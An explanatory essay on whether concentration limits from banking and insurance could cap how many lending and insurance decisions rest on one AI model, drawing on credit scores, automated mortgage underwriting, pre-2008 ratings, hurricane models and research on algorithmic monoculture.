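# Concentration limits in lending and insurance as a model for limiting the authority of AI systems

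## What is a concentration limit, and what would one on AI decisions limit?

A concentration limit caps how much of a firm's risk may depend on one source, usually as a share of the firm's capital. Capital is the owners' money, which absorbs losses before depositors or policyholders lose anything. Banks have long worked under such limits because a bank that lends too much to one company can fail if that company fails. Insurers restrict how many houses they cover along a single stretch of coast for much the same reason.

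Lenders and insurers also depend on models, the statistical or AI systems that help them choose customers and set prices. A model that wrongly approves ten thousand small loans can cost a bank as much as the collapse of one large borrower. Regulators could perhaps limit how many consequential decisions rest on one model, somewhat as they limit how much a bank lends to one borrower. A more ambitious version would also limit what an AI system may do on its own. Whether the reasoning extends that far depends on what a concentration limit restricts, which is easiest to see in an ordinary loan.

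### How lenders and insurers decide

Underwriting means deciding whether to lend to or insure someone, and on what terms. Suppose a customer asks to borrow 10,000 from a bank. The bank looks at the customer's income, existing debts and repayment history, and estimates how likely they are to default. If it puts that chance at 2% and expects to recover 40% of the money after a default, its expected loss is 2% of 6,000, or 120. The interest has to cover that loss as well as the bank's other costs. If it can't, the bank lends less, asks for security or refuses. Similarly, if a house has a 1 in 500 chance each year of a fire costing 200,000, an insurer expects to pay an average of 400 a year in claims, and bases the premium on that figure.

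A scoring model estimates how likely the customer is to default. Its developers take past loans with known outcomes and fit a formula, or a large set of decision trees (chains of yes-or-no questions about the applicant), to separate the borrowers who repaid from those who did not. The model then gives each new application a numerical score. *AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025), an article by staff of the European Central Bank (ECB) and national supervisors, reports that decision trees are the main method in AI credit scoring and that banks say these models assess risk more accurately and lower default rates.

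The bank's policy determines how a score leads to a lending decision. For instance, the bank might accept everyone above one cut-off, refuse everyone below another and send the rest to a loan officer. The decision is automated if the system applies the cut-offs and no person looks at the file, but the model has only made a recommendation if an officer sees the score and can overrule it.

In practice, it can be hard to tell whether a model is advising or deciding. The ECB's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025) records what thirteen banks told supervisors between May and August of that year. Their scoring models advised human decision-makers, except on small retail loans, which the banks often automated. But the banks disagreed about what having a "human in the loop" meant, and in some cases the human only explained the decision to customers who asked. In those cases the model made the decision,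 whatever the bank calls the arrangement. The model also largely decides when an officer signs whatever it recommends.

### One borrower, forty borrowers, one model

Suppose one bank with 100 of capital lends 40 to a single borrower, and a second bank, also with 100, lends 1 to each of forty borrowers. Each borrower has a 2% chance of defaulting this year, and a default wipes out the whole loan. Both banks have an expected loss of 0.8, but the first has a 2% chance of losing 40, two fifths of its capital. If the borrowers default independently of one another, the second has about one chance in 850 of losing 5 or more. A firm's exposure is the amount it could lose if a given borrower, vendor or model fails. Exposure rules are meant to prevent positions like the first bank's, and the usual international ceiling, a quarter of a bank's core capital, would forbid its loan.

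Spreading loans across many borrowers protects a bank much less if their defaults are not independent. If all forty borrowers work at the same mine and the mine closes, the second bank is in nearly as much trouble as the first. A shared model can undo the benefit of spreading in another way. Suppose one model approved all forty loans, and its developers had trained it only on years of rising house prices. It put the chance of default at 2%, but the true chance is 10%. The bank's expected loss is then 4, five times what it charged for. The expected loss would still be 4 if the bank had lent 0.01 to each of four thousand borrowers chosen by the same model, because it would still be relying on one judgment about all of them.

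This kind of dependence can build up inside a single firm. A motor insurer might use one model to price nine in ten of its policies. If the model underestimates repair costs for electric cars, the insurer underprices nearly every electric car it covers and bears the loss from its own capital. The firm can in principle see this concentration because it owns the records.

When many firms depend on one vendor, no single customer can see the full extent of that dependence. If twenty banks rent the same general-purpose model and the vendor ships a faulty update, all twenty get the fault at once, even if each bank uses the model sparingly. For *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance surveyed 352 financial firms between October 2025 and January 2026 and found that 76% used models from OpenAI and 57% used Google's. Firms could name several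 providers, so the figures show how widely each vendor is used but little about how many decisions depend on it. According to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026), Weistroffer's ECB paper, *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry* (2026), found that common technology can expose institutions to shared risks even when they apply it to different tasks.

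Lenders' models can also make the same errors without a common supplier. Forty lenders might each build a scoring model in-house, from similar credit records and with similar techniques, and all forty might misjudge the same people, such as recent immigrants or the self-employed. This is usually called algorithmic monoculture, a term that covers both many decision-makers relying on one model and many relying on models built alike. It produces correlated errors, which tend to occur together and so do not average out over many decisions. An applicant may then be refused by every lender, which is called outcome homogenization. Most of the banks in the ECB's workshops built their own scoring models, mainly from decision trees. This avoids reliance on a shared vendor's model, but the banks' errors could still be correlated. Capping any one model's share of a bank's decisions, or any one vendor's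 share of the market, would not address this problem.

### Decision share and authority

To cap a model's role, a regulator first needs a way to measure it. Decision share is the fraction of a defined set of decisions, weighted by what is at stake, that one model makes or in practice determines. Suppose a bank rules on 1,000 loan applications in a year. A model alone handles 900 of them, for 5,000 each, and loan officers handle the other 100, for 500,000 each. The model's share is 90% by count but only about 8% by money (4.5 million out of 54.5 million). If the officers see the same model's recommendation on the large loans and always follow it, the model in practice determines those decisions too, and its share is 100% on either measure.

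Authority is the set of actions a person or system may take without further approval, with limits on amount and access. A junior loan officer may have authority to approve loans of up to 50,000 alone and need a second signature above that. An AI agent is a system that takes a goal, plans the steps and carries them out through other software. Its authority includes the payments it can release and the customer records it can change.

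A system can make a large share of a bank's decisions and have little power to act, or the reverse. The scoring model behind 95% of a bank's small loans may only be able to return a number. An agent that matches incoming payments to invoices may make a tiny fraction of the bank's decisions, none of them large, yet hold credentials that would let it redirect a transfer of any size. A ceiling on decision share would restrict the scoring model but not the agent. It could even make matters worse. If the bank met the ceiling by dividing the invoice work among four vendors' agents, each agent's share would fall to a quarter of the original, but four systems could redirect a transfer instead of one.

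A concentration limit on AI decisions, taken literally, limits the damage from many decisions going wrong for the same reason. It does not limit the damage from a single unauthorised or mistaken act, for which the closer precedent in finance is the loan officer's approval limit.

### What generative and agentic AI does in lending and insurance now

Generative AI produces text, code or images from a large general-purpose model. Agentic AI adds the ability to plan and act. Financial firms have adopted both quickly, but the headline adoption figures give little information about who approves a loan or sets a premium.

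In the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's survey, 71% of firms were at least piloting generative AI and 52% agentic AI, with 23% running agents at a more mature stage. In credit risk and underwriting, 54% reported piloting or using AI. These figures do not show that agents underwrite loans at many firms, because the 54% covers AI of every type, including the scoring models that banks have used for years, and four of the five most common uses of AI were back-office functions. The firms also volunteered and assessed themselves, and more than a third had fewer than fifty employees.

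The ECB's workshops give more direct evidence on lending. Ten of the thirteen banks used AI for credit scoring, but none used generative AI for it, citing development time, cost and doubts about trustworthiness. They preferred models built for the specific kind of loan, and none let a model go on learning after deployment. Singh and colleagues warn against generalising from so few banks, and the workshops took place in mid-2025, a long time ago in this field. However, a later speech by a member of the ECB's Supervisory Board, *Technology is neutral, governance is not* (Machado, 2026), is consistent with their findings. Machado put AI use among large European banks at more than 85% and listed three main areas where banks were deploying generative AI, which were IT operations, legal and document analysis, and front-line work such as customer support, but not loan approval. The consultancy McKinsey's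 undated *Banking on gen AI in the credit business* describes most institutions as testing generative AI in credit and most banks as having only recently begun to deploy agents.

The EU's insurance authority, EIOPA (2026), surveyed 347 insurers in 25 countries and found that nearly two thirds used generative AI, mostly at the proof-of-concept stage. Of the reported uses, 64% were internal tools, such as those for extracting data from medical reports, drafting contracts or assisting underwriters. DLA Piper's *EIOPA survey on GenAI and insurance* (2026) counts only 84 of the 957 uses as agentic, 49 of them for customer-facing work such as chatbots. Insurers expected agents to spread more widely into claims and underwriting in three to five years. Mitton and Smith (2026), in *Generative AI EU Market Survey*, interpret the same results as showing limited appetite for deploying agents for now.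 The AI that helps set premiums has mostly been conventional machine learning. EIOPA found in 2024 that half of non-life insurers used AI, in areas including pricing and underwriting, and that most of it was of this kind.

In August, Carrier Management (2026) reported an industry survey figure of 46% for agentic AI in "actuarial, underwriting, and pricing", which is hard to reconcile with the evidence above. Some of the gap with EIOPA's figure may be real, since the survey is newer and adoption is fast, but some surely arises because EIOPA counted individual uses. It is also unclear from the report whether the agents set prices or help the people who do. Insurance Journal (2026), covering another survey in May, also listed underwriting among the areas where insurers' live use of AI was most evident, but its examples were analysing large data sets and sorting submissions by risk.

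On this evidence, generative and agentic AI mostly prepares decisions that people or older models then make. But an assistant that summarises a forty-page medical report for an underwriter can determine the price by leaving out one line, and no survey would record it as having priced anything. If regulators capped AI's share of decisions today and counted only formal approvals, the cap would mainly restrict conventional scoring models and barely affect the newer systems that prompted the worry.

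### Whether any regulator has set such a cap

No regulator appears to have capped the share of a firm's lending or insurance decisions that one AI model may make. This is hard to prove, because a supervisor could have privately imposed such a cap on a single firm.

SR 26-2, the US guidance on model risk that replaced SR 11-7 in April 2026, excludes generative and agentic AI, and the banking agencies said that month that they planned to ask for public comment on both. Meanwhile, bank examiners have been asking about the authority of banks' AI systems. PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), relaying a Reuters report from June, says the questions include whether AI systems can reach data beyond their authorised limits and whether the bank can shut them down. By October, regulators were also asking whether banks could control increasingly autonomous systems, according to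 *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026). US state insurance regulators are piloting a tool for examining insurers' AI governance and their high-risk models in underwriting, pricing and claims, according to Insurance Business' *P&C policyholders warm to AI tools, but not to AI decision-makers*.

In Europe, Machado said the ECB planned to keep monitoring and to pay closer attention to generative AI. According to EconoTimes' summary, Weistroffer's paper recommended stronger oversight of critical providers and better data on AI use. A cap on any one model's share of decisions would need better data first, because the surveys count the firms that use AI or the ways they use it, and none counts the decisions each model makes.

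## Which models do many lenders and insurers share, and what has that cost?

Lenders and insurers relied on shared models long before generative AI, and some of those arrangements have lasted long enough for their drawbacks to be visible. For decades American mortgage lenders priced loans with one company's credit score, and most still send applications through one of two underwriting systems. Before 2008, investors around the world trusted three rating agencies' models of mortgage securities. Property insurers get their hurricane estimates from a few specialist vendors.

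### One credit score for most American lenders

A credit score is a number, usually between 300 and 850, that ranks people by how likely they are to fall behind on their debts, based on their borrowing records. The Fair Isaac Corporation (FICO) designs the best-known formula, which uses records held by three credit bureaus (Equifax, Experian and TransUnion). In a letter urging the Federal Trade Commission to investigate FICO, Hawley (2026), a US senator, wrote that about 90% of lenders use the company's product.

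FICO had even more control over mortgage lending. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies, buy mortgages that meet their standards, called conforming loans, and guarantee them against default. The Federal Housing Finance Agency, which regulates both companies, says on its policy page *Credit Scores* that for decades they accepted scores from only one model, Classic FICO. A lender that wanted to sell them a loan had to buy that score, whatever its opinion of the model.

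One cost was a higher price for mortgage scores. Hawley put the wholesale price at $10 in 2026, up from $0.60 five years earlier, after FICO doubled it in a single year. FICO replied, in Fox Business' *Hawley urges Trump DOJ to investigate FICO for 'monopoly'*, that its royalty makes up about 15% of what lenders pay for a bundle of credit reports and scores. It also said that lenders still choose its scores for the nearly 30% of mortgages they make outside the Fannie and Freddie programmes. The second point is a fair reply to the claim that the government created the monopoly, but it also suggests that ending the official requirement would not by itself end the dependence.

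The shared model was also outdated. CBS News described Classic FICO as based on data from the 1990s and ignoring on-time rent payments, and reported that Fannie and Freddie had resisted requests since 2014 to allow a newer model. A tenant with ten years of on-time rent payments and no credit card would therefore look weak to every lender that sold mortgages to Fannie and Freddie. An official purchasing rule thus produced outcome homogenization. Chopra said in *Prepared Remarks of CFPB Director Rohit Chopra at the FinRegLab AI Conference* that FICO's monopoly "offers cautionary lessons" for AI in finance.

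The remedy was to add a rival supplier, which took eight years. A 2018 law required FHFA to set up a process for approving other models. In 2022 the agency approved two, FICO's newer 10T and VantageScore 4.0, which belongs to a joint venture of the three credit bureaus. It planned to make lenders deliver both scores with every loan, but in July 2025 it said they could instead choose between Classic FICO and VantageScore for each loan. A limited rollout began in April 2026, and on September 9 Fannie and Freddie opened VantageScore to all their approved lenders.

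VantageScore's share of newly securitized mortgages rose from 5% in September to more than 20% in October, according to company figures reported in *VantageScore captures over 20% of mortgage securitization market* (Rodriguez, 2026). These figures are hard to reconcile with the share of more than 9% that *Pulte targets FICO ‘monopolies’ while lenders shift to VantageScore* (Bolivar, 2026) gives for the 50-lender pilot that ended in early September. *FHFA sets target of September 2028 for full rollout of FICO 10T* (Once, 2026) gives target dates for FICO 10T of December 2027 for the first pilot loans and September 2028 for general use. FHFA expects to retire Classic FICO eventually but has set no date.

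The two-score requirement would have given Fannie and Freddie a second opinion on every loan. Because it was dropped, a lender can get both scores and submit only the higher one. In *“Lender choice” introduces a bias to default rates for mortgage underwriting* (2025), a white paper from the actuarial firm Milliman, Glowacki, Huff and Ludden calculated what would happen if lenders always did this. They took 45 million mortgages made between 2013 and 2023 that had both scores, assigned each loan the higher score, and counted how many borrowers ever fell 90 days behind. Among borrowers scoring 700 to 719, the default rate was 5.5% under Classic FICO and 5.4% under VantageScore, but 7.2% under the higher of the two. Across the score bands, the increase in the default rate averaged about 30%.

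Each borrower's risk and the total number of defaults stayed the same in this exercise. But each score is wrong about some people, and a lender who always picks the higher one tends to pick the one that overstates the borrower's creditworthiness. Since fees depend on the score, Fannie and Freddie would collect less for carrying the same risk. Glowacki and colleagues cite an American Enterprise Institute estimate that Fannie and Freddie's guarantee fees would fall by 10% to 13%.

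Whether lenders will behave this way is less certain. The data include no loans from the 2008 crisis and none that Classic FICO had kept out of the market. In *The Cost of Misinformation* (2026), VantageScore rejects the idea that choice leads to gaming and accuses two organisations that raised such concerns of conflicts of interest, though it has an interest of its own. But the incentive to pick the higher score grew in October. Until then, as Bolivar explains, lenders had to subtract 20 points from a VantageScore before pricing a loan. Now one fee schedule covers both scores. An executive at United Wholesale Mortgage, a large lender, has described borrowers with a FICO score of 642 and a VantageScore of 708.

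The second supplier, VantageScore, is also not fully independent, because the three credit bureaus own it and both formulas use their records. If a bureau wrongly records a missed payment, both scores are likely to fall. Competition may well hold down the price, which was the politicians' main complaint, but it offers little protection against errors in the shared data.

### Two systems that approve most conforming mortgages

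Credit scores now matter more for a conforming loan's price than for its approval. A lender finds out whether Fannie or Freddie will buy a loan by entering the applicant's income, debts, savings and property details into an automated underwriting system, which returns a recommendation. Fannie's system is Desktop Underwriter, and Freddie's is Loan Product Advisor, formerly Loan Prospector.

*Automated Underwriting and Housing Market Dynamics* (Johnson and Tzur-Ilan, 2025) reports that lenders used these two systems to underwrite around two thirds of US mortgages made in 2023, including many that they never sold to either company. Desktop Underwriter accounted for 72.6% of the mortgages made that year after approval by one of the two systems, according to *Denial Rates in GSE AU Declined Slightly in 2023* (Bancroft, 2024). Together, these figures imply that one model recommended about half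 of the US mortgages made in 2023.

Its decision share is probably lower than that, because lenders do not always follow its recommendations. Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2024), in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, used confidential application records to compare the systems' recommendations with lenders' decisions. They found that lenders often impose stricter standards of their own, called overlays, and reject applicants the system would accept. Lenders that want to sell a loan find it much harder to approve an applicant the system would not accept.

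FHFA's opening of the credit score market has little effect on any of this. Fannie Mae's *Desktop Underwriter Credit Risk Assessment Updates* explains that the system does not use credit scores to assess risk. It evaluates the borrower's credit history with Fannie's own models, and in November 2025 Fannie dropped the minimum score it had required to run the assessment. A lender that switches from FICO to VantageScore may get its customer a different price, but Desktop Underwriter's recommendation stays the same.

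The best evidence on the effects of sharing these systems comes from the 1990s, when they were new. Freddie launched Loan Prospector with lending rules drawn from a statistical analysis of past defaults. Fannie's system, released at about the same time, at first only automated the company's existing manual rules. Lenders mostly adopted the system of the company they already sold loans to. This let Johnson and Tzur-Ilan compare two groups of lenders in the same postal areas. Both groups had automated, but only one had changed its rules.

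Manual guidelines had typically held a borrower's monthly debt payments to 36% of income, while Loan Prospector reportedly accepted up to 72% for borrowers with offsetting strengths such as a big down payment. Lenders that adopted it made 17% more loans that were large relative to the borrower's income. House prices then rose faster where Loan Prospector's early users had more of the market. An extra 4.4 percentage points of market share was associated with prices 1.8% higher by 1996 and 3.9% higher by 2000. Automation itself had a comparatively small effect, cutting about two days from the time it took to close a loan.

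The more important finding for concentration is that markets began to move together. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan found that house prices and lending in two counties became more correlated the more their lenders came to share a system. They estimate that if each county has a different lender with 10% of the market, and both lenders adopt Loan Prospector, the correlation between the counties' annual house price growth rises by about 16 percentage points. The effect was far smaller in most pairs of counties, because few had that much of their lending done by early users. But it can occur even when no lender is big, so a regulator who looked only at lenders' sizes would miss it.

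Researchers disagree about how much this contributed to the national housing boom. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan calculate that adoption of the systems could explain around half of the growth in house prices between 1993 and 2005, or about a fifth if they exclude the effect of rising prices on buyers' expectations of further rises. They call this a back-of-the-envelope figure, and it assumes that effects measured between neighbourhoods also hold for the whole country, where money for lending might have run short. In a 2019 study of the same technology, the economists Foote, Loewenstein and Willen concluded that it had not affected house prices. They worked mainly from national patterns, whereas Johnson and Tzur-Ilan could see which systems each lender adopted and when. This detail makes their local results fairly persuasive, but their national figure deserves much less weight.

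Shared rules may also have helped some applicants, because the automated underwriting systems cannot use race or neighbourhood. Bhutta and colleagues found that in 2018 and 2019, lenders refused Black applicants about 2 percentage points more often than white applicants with similar recorded finances. A well-known study of the early 1990s found a gap of about 8 points. Bhutta and colleagues credit better compliance with fair-lending law for the smaller gap, but note that automated underwriting can reduce biased decisions. A central model gives loan officers less discretion, and so less room to discriminate. It does not correct unequal finances, and lenders still refused about 18% of Black applicants, more than twice the rate for white applicants.

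Regulators never treated the systems' dominance as a problem to fix. The government took control of Fannie and Freddie in 2008 because of their losses and left both systems running.

### AAA ratings and the assumption about correlation

Standard & Poor's (S&P), Moody's and Fitch rated nearly all American mortgage-backed securities before 2008. A bank created such a security by pooling several thousand mortgages and selling notes that ranked in order of repayment. Losses fell first on the junior notes and reached the senior notes only when the junior ones were wiped out. The agencies had to estimate how likely losses were to reach the senior notes, which depended heavily on whether homeowners would default independently or together.

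The risk to the senior note depends heavily on whether the mortgages default independently. Suppose a pool holds 100 mortgages, each with a 5% chance of defaulting this year, and a default wipes out the whole loan. The senior note loses money only if 16 or more default. If the defaults are independent, the chance of that is about 1 in 27,000. Now suppose house prices fall across the country one year in twenty. In such a year each mortgage has a 24% chance of default, and in any other year 4%. Each mortgage's overall chance of default is still 5%, so someone checking the loans one at a time would notice no difference. But the senior note now loses money in almost every slump, so its chance of a loss in any given year rises to about 1 in 20.

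The rating agencies knew that defaults were correlated, but they underestimated how strongly and gave little weight to a nationwide fall in house prices. Congress's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission traced one Citigroup pool of 4,499 subprime mortgages from 2006. The agencies gave 78% of its value their top rating, AAA. Bankers then combined the lower-rated notes from many such pools into collateralized debt obligations, or CDOs. The agencies also gave about 80% of a typical mortgage CDO an AAA rating, although the CDO consisted mostly of notes rated well below that.

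This second step relied on the correlation assumption much more than the first. Junior notes from different pools would survive ordinary local trouble, but they would all fail if prices fell everywhere.

S&P's model gave an AAA-rated CDO a 0.12% chance of defaulting within five years. About 28% defaulted, according to internal S&P figures cited in Nate Silver's 2012 book *The Signal and the Noise*. The original mortgage securities did far better. Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated AAA in 2006, but a downgrade doesn't mean that investors lost money. The economists Juan Ospina and Harald Uhlig followed the payments on mortgage securities to the end of 2013 and found that the AAA-rated ones had lost 2.3% on average. The ratings did worst where they depended most on the correlation assumption, which is good evidence that the assumption was at fault.

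There were other faults. The banks that issued the securities also paid for the ratings, and could take their business to another agency. The agencies underestimated the risk of the individual loans. S&P also made its CDO software available to bankers, who could adjust a pool until it barely qualified for the rating they wanted. Mortgage lenders that can now choose between two credit scores have a milder version of the same opportunity.

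Federal rules increased the damage by tying banks' capital requirements to the ratings. Under a 2001 rule, an American bank needed $4 of capital to hold $100 of ordinary mortgages, but only $1.60 to hold $100 of AAA-rated mortgage securities. This gave banks a reason to hold whatever the agencies rated AAA, and left them with less capital to absorb losses if the ratings they all relied on were wrong.

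Congress responded in 2010 with the Dodd-Frank Act. Section 939A gave every federal agency a year to find where its regulations relied on credit ratings, and then required it to replace those references with a standard of creditworthiness it considered appropriate. Bank regulators replaced "investment grade" ratings with a requirement that banks judge for themselves whether an issuer has adequate capacity to pay. For securitized loans, they wrote a formula based on the type of loan, how many borrowers are behind on payments and how much junior debt absorbs losses first.

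Section 939A withdrew the government's endorsement of ratings, but investors were free to keep using them and have done so. The three agencies still account for about 95% of outstanding ratings, according to the Securities and Exchange Commission. The replacements for ratings can also be shared models. If the regulators' securitization formula misjudges a deal, every bank that uses it makes the same mistake. State insurance regulators, whom section 939A does not bind, stopped relying on ratings for residential mortgage securities in 2009 and hired the investment firm PIMCO to model the losses instead. Insurers' capital requirements for those securities then depended on one firm's model rather than those of three agencies.

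### Hurricane models and the revision of 2011

An insurer can learn a lot about kitchen fires from its own claims because it sees so many every year, but it can learn much less that way about a hurricane that strikes Miami once in a century. Since Hurricane Andrew bankrupted several Florida insurers in 1992, the industry has relied on catastrophe models to estimate the risk of such rare disasters. Three suppliers have dominated: AIR, now part of Verisk; RMS, which Moody's bought in 2021; and EQECAT, which later became part of CoreLogic.

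The models simulate tens of thousands of years of storms, calculate the wind speed at each insured address and estimate the damage it would do to that type of building. They then apply the terms of the policies to find what the insurer would pay. The loss exceeded in only 1% of the simulated years is the insurer's "one-in-100-year" loss. Insurers use such figures to set premiums and to decide how much reinsurance (insurance for insurers) to buy. Rating agencies use them to judge whether an insurer has enough capital.

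RMS released version 11 of its US hurricane model in February 2011. Wind records and claims from recent storms, including Hurricane Ike in 2008, had led the company to conclude that winds weaken more slowly over land than it had assumed. The new version raised estimated losses for many insurers, particularly on inland property, and reportedly doubled them for some, even though their policies had not changed and no new storm had struck.

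The revision still had consequences. Suppose an insurer has resources of 100 and a one-in-100-year loss of 80, and the revision raises that loss to 120. The insurer then has to raise capital, buy reinsurance or drop policies. Competitors that use the same model have to do the same at the same time, often turning to the same reinsurers. A revision to a shared model can therefore raise the price of protection for everyone. Researchers have also explored this danger in simulated insurance markets.

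If RMS was right about inland winds, the revision improved its figures, and the harm from sharing its model came earlier, when its customers were all undercharging for the same houses. An earlier revision is harder to defend. In 2006 RMS switched its main estimates from the long-run average of hurricanes to a five-year forecast, which raised expected annual losses in Florida and along the Gulf coast by about 40%. Paige St. John of the *Sarasota Herald-Tribune* reported in 2010 that the forecast rested on the opinions of four scientists who had met for a few hours in a Bermuda hotel, and that it created an $82 billion gap between the money insurers had and the money they apparently needed. The next five hurricane seasons brought fewer American landfalls than RMS had forecast.

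Florida already had a body to review such models, the Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology, which its legislature created in 1995. Its members include actuaries and experts in meteorology, engineering, statistics and computing. The commission publishes standards, and each vendor files a long public document explaining how its model meets them. A team of specialists then visits the vendor to inspect the parts it keeps secret, including the code. Insurers that use a model to justify home insurance rates in Florida must use one the commission has accepted. The state also paid for a public hurricane model, built by a group led by Florida International University, which regulators can compare with the commercial ones.

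Review limited how insurers could use the disputed five-year forecast. The commission's standards call for storm frequencies based on the historical record, so insurers could not use the forecast to justify their rates directly. But reinsurers can price with any model, and insurers can include part of their reinsurance costs in their rates, so the forecast could still affect what homeowners pay. Such a review can catch a badly built model, but it does not stop most of the market from relying on a well-built one that turns out to be wrong.

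### Would a cap have helped?

No regulator in these four cases limited how many decisions could rest on one model. FHFA brought in a rival model, Congress withdrew official endorsement and Florida reviewed the models in public, while the mortgage underwriting systems changed little. A cap would have helped most in the hurricane case, because the vendors build their models separately and revise them at different times. Suppose an insurer had averaged RMS's estimate with an equal one from AIR. If version 11 had raised RMS's estimate by 40% and AIR's had not changed, the average would have risen by 20%. Some insurers blend models this way voluntarily.

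Limiting each rating agency to a third of mortgage securities would have changed very little, because all three underestimated how many homeowners would default together. A cap on Loan Prospector might have slowed the spread of looser lending in 1995. But by about 1998 Fannie had adopted similar rules, so a lender that reached its limit with one system would have got much the same answer from the other. A cap on FICO scores would have pushed lenders towards a different formula that uses the same credit bureaus' records.

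## Do decisions made by the same or similar models go wrong together?

A lender can tolerate a model that gets 2% of its decisions wrong every year, because the interest it charges can cover a steady loss. A model that gets 1.3% wrong in most years and nearly 16% wrong in one year out of twenty has the same average error rate, but the bad year might bankrupt the lender. The two models differ in how much their errors cluster in the same year.

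### Ten thousand decisions

Suppose a lender makes n decisions, each with a probability p of being wrong. The correlation between two decisions, r, is 0 if an error in one gives no information about the other, and 1 if the two are always right or wrong together. The expected share of wrong decisions is p, whatever r is. But the variance of that share, which measures how far it tends to stray from its average, is

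p(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)r] / n

Suppose each of n decisions has probability p of being wrong, and the errors in any two decisions have correlation r. Each decision then adds p(1 − p) to the variance of the number of errors, and each ordered pair of decisions adds r times that amount. Dividing the total by n² gives the variance of the share of decisions that are wrong. Ten thousand decisions form about 100 million ordered pairs, so even a small correlation can account for most of the variance.

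With 10,000 decisions and an error rate of 2%, the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is 0.14 percentage points if errors are independent. The share of wrong decisions would stay between about 1.7% and 2.3% in almost every year. Even a correlation between errors of r = 0.05 raises the standard deviation to about 3.1 points. The model with one bad year in twenty has this correlation.

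Lending to more people hardly reduces this risk. The variance cannot fall below p(1 − p)r, so the standard deviation would still be 3.1 points with a million decisions. By this measure, 10,000 decisions with a correlation of 0.05 are about as risky as 20 independent ones. Similarly, the rating agencies' models failed before 2008 because they assumed too low a correlation between mortgage defaults.

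A second model might help more. Suppose the lender sends half its applications to another model that is equally accurate. The standard deviation falls from 3.1 points to 2.2 if the two models' errors are unrelated, but stays at 3.1 if both go wrong in the same years. A limit on any one model's share of decisions is therefore useful only to the extent that the other models go wrong at different times.

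Most research on this subject measures whether two models are wrong about the same person, which determines whether an applicant whom one lender wrongly refuses can get a loan from another. A lender's solvency depends more on whether errors about different people happen in the same year. The two problems often have the same cause, such as a gap in everyone's training data, but research on the first doesn't measure the second.

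### How a better model can lead to worse choices

Sharing a model can do harm even in ordinary years. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that two competing firms can each have good reason to adopt a more accurate shared algorithm, yet together make worse choices than they did without it. Their example is hiring, but they had loan applicants in mind too.

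Suppose two lenders each have money for one loan, and three applicants would bring in profits of 1,000, 600 and 200. The lenders choose in random order, and each takes the remaining applicant it ranks highest. Each lender's staff rank the three correctly 80% of the time. The other 20% of the time, they misread the best applicant's file and put that person last. The two lenders' staff make this mistake independently. A vendor offers both lenders an algorithm that makes the same mistake 6% of the time.

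If both lenders rely on their staff, the best applicant goes without a loan only when both teams make the mistake, which has a 4% chance. If both use the algorithm, the chance is 6%, because the second lender repeats the first one's mistake. Missing the best applicant costs the lenders 800 between them, so their combined expected profit falls from 1,568 to 1,552.

Neither lender would want to go back alone, though. If its rival relies on staff, a lender that adopts the algorithm raises its expected profit from 784 to 823. If the rival has adopted it, a lender expects 776 by doing the same and 767 by relying on staff. So both adopt it, and each expects to make 776 instead of the 784 each would make if both relied on staff.

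In this example, the trap exists only while the algorithm's error rate is between 4% and about 7.7%. A more accurate algorithm would leave both lenders better off, and with a less accurate one, at least one lender would do better to keep its staff.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that there is a range of accuracy in which both firms adopt the algorithm and end up worse off, provided two conditions hold. First, when two independent rankings disagree about who is best, the top choice in either one must still be better on average than its second choice. Second, the firm that chooses second must do better when its rival's ranking is less accurate, because the rival then leaves better people behind. The proof starts from an algorithm just accurate enough that a firm whose rival uses it would earn the same by adopting it as by keeping its own staff. The firm would earn more by using its staff against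 a rival that also used staff, because that rival would be a weaker competitor. So both firms would be better off if the algorithm did not exist. A very slightly more accurate algorithm makes adoption the better choice for each firm but still leaves both worse off than they would be without it.

The losses that Kleinberg and Raghavan calculate are small. In one case with three candidates, the total quality of the people hired is about 4% lower. In another, with three firms and four candidates, each firm gets 0.551 instead of 0.552. Under one standard description of ranking errors, sharing an algorithm makes no difference, and under another, with fifteen candidates, a firm can do better by using the same algorithm as its rival. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest possible loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to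 pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. Kleinberg and Raghavan's result shows that a more accurate model does not necessarily improve everyone's decisions, but by itself it would be a weak reason for a cap.

### What applicants lose and gain

Kleinberg and Raghavan count only the firms' gains and assume that applicants accept any offer. In *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, Peng and Garg (2023) gave applicants their own preferences and found that applicants can benefit when firms share an algorithm.

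In this model, many firms compete for a large number of applicants, and there are fewer places than applicants. Firms estimate each applicant's true value with some random error. They either all use the same estimate or each make their own independent one. Each firm sets a cutoff score that just fills its places, and applicants take the offer they like best.

Peng and Garg reach a stronger version of Kleinberg and Raghavan's conclusion about firms. When estimates are independent, an applicant gets a place if the highest of many scores clears the cutoff. As the number of firms grows, that highest score separates stronger applicants from weaker ones almost perfectly, provided very large errors are rare enough. When firms share one estimate, adding firms does not reduce its errors.

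The number of places is fixed, so the same number of applicants get one whether firms share an estimate or make independent ones. With a shared estimate, anyone good enough for one firm is good enough for all, so every successful applicant gets their first choice, whereas with independent estimates many have to settle for a firm they like less. Sharing also removes the advantage of sending out dozens of applications, which richer applicants can more easily afford. But some strong applicants are more likely to end up with nothing, because one unlucky score counts at every firm.

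The finding that no more people are shut out depends on the number of places being fixed. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, accept that if firms hired everyone above a fixed score, independent algorithms would let more people through. They object that independent algorithms would then be creating jobs. That objection is fair for hiring but not for lending, because a bank with enough funding typically lends to everyone above its cut-off, and it does not lower the cut-off when it has refused too many people. A shared model can therefore increase the number of people who cannot borrow at all.

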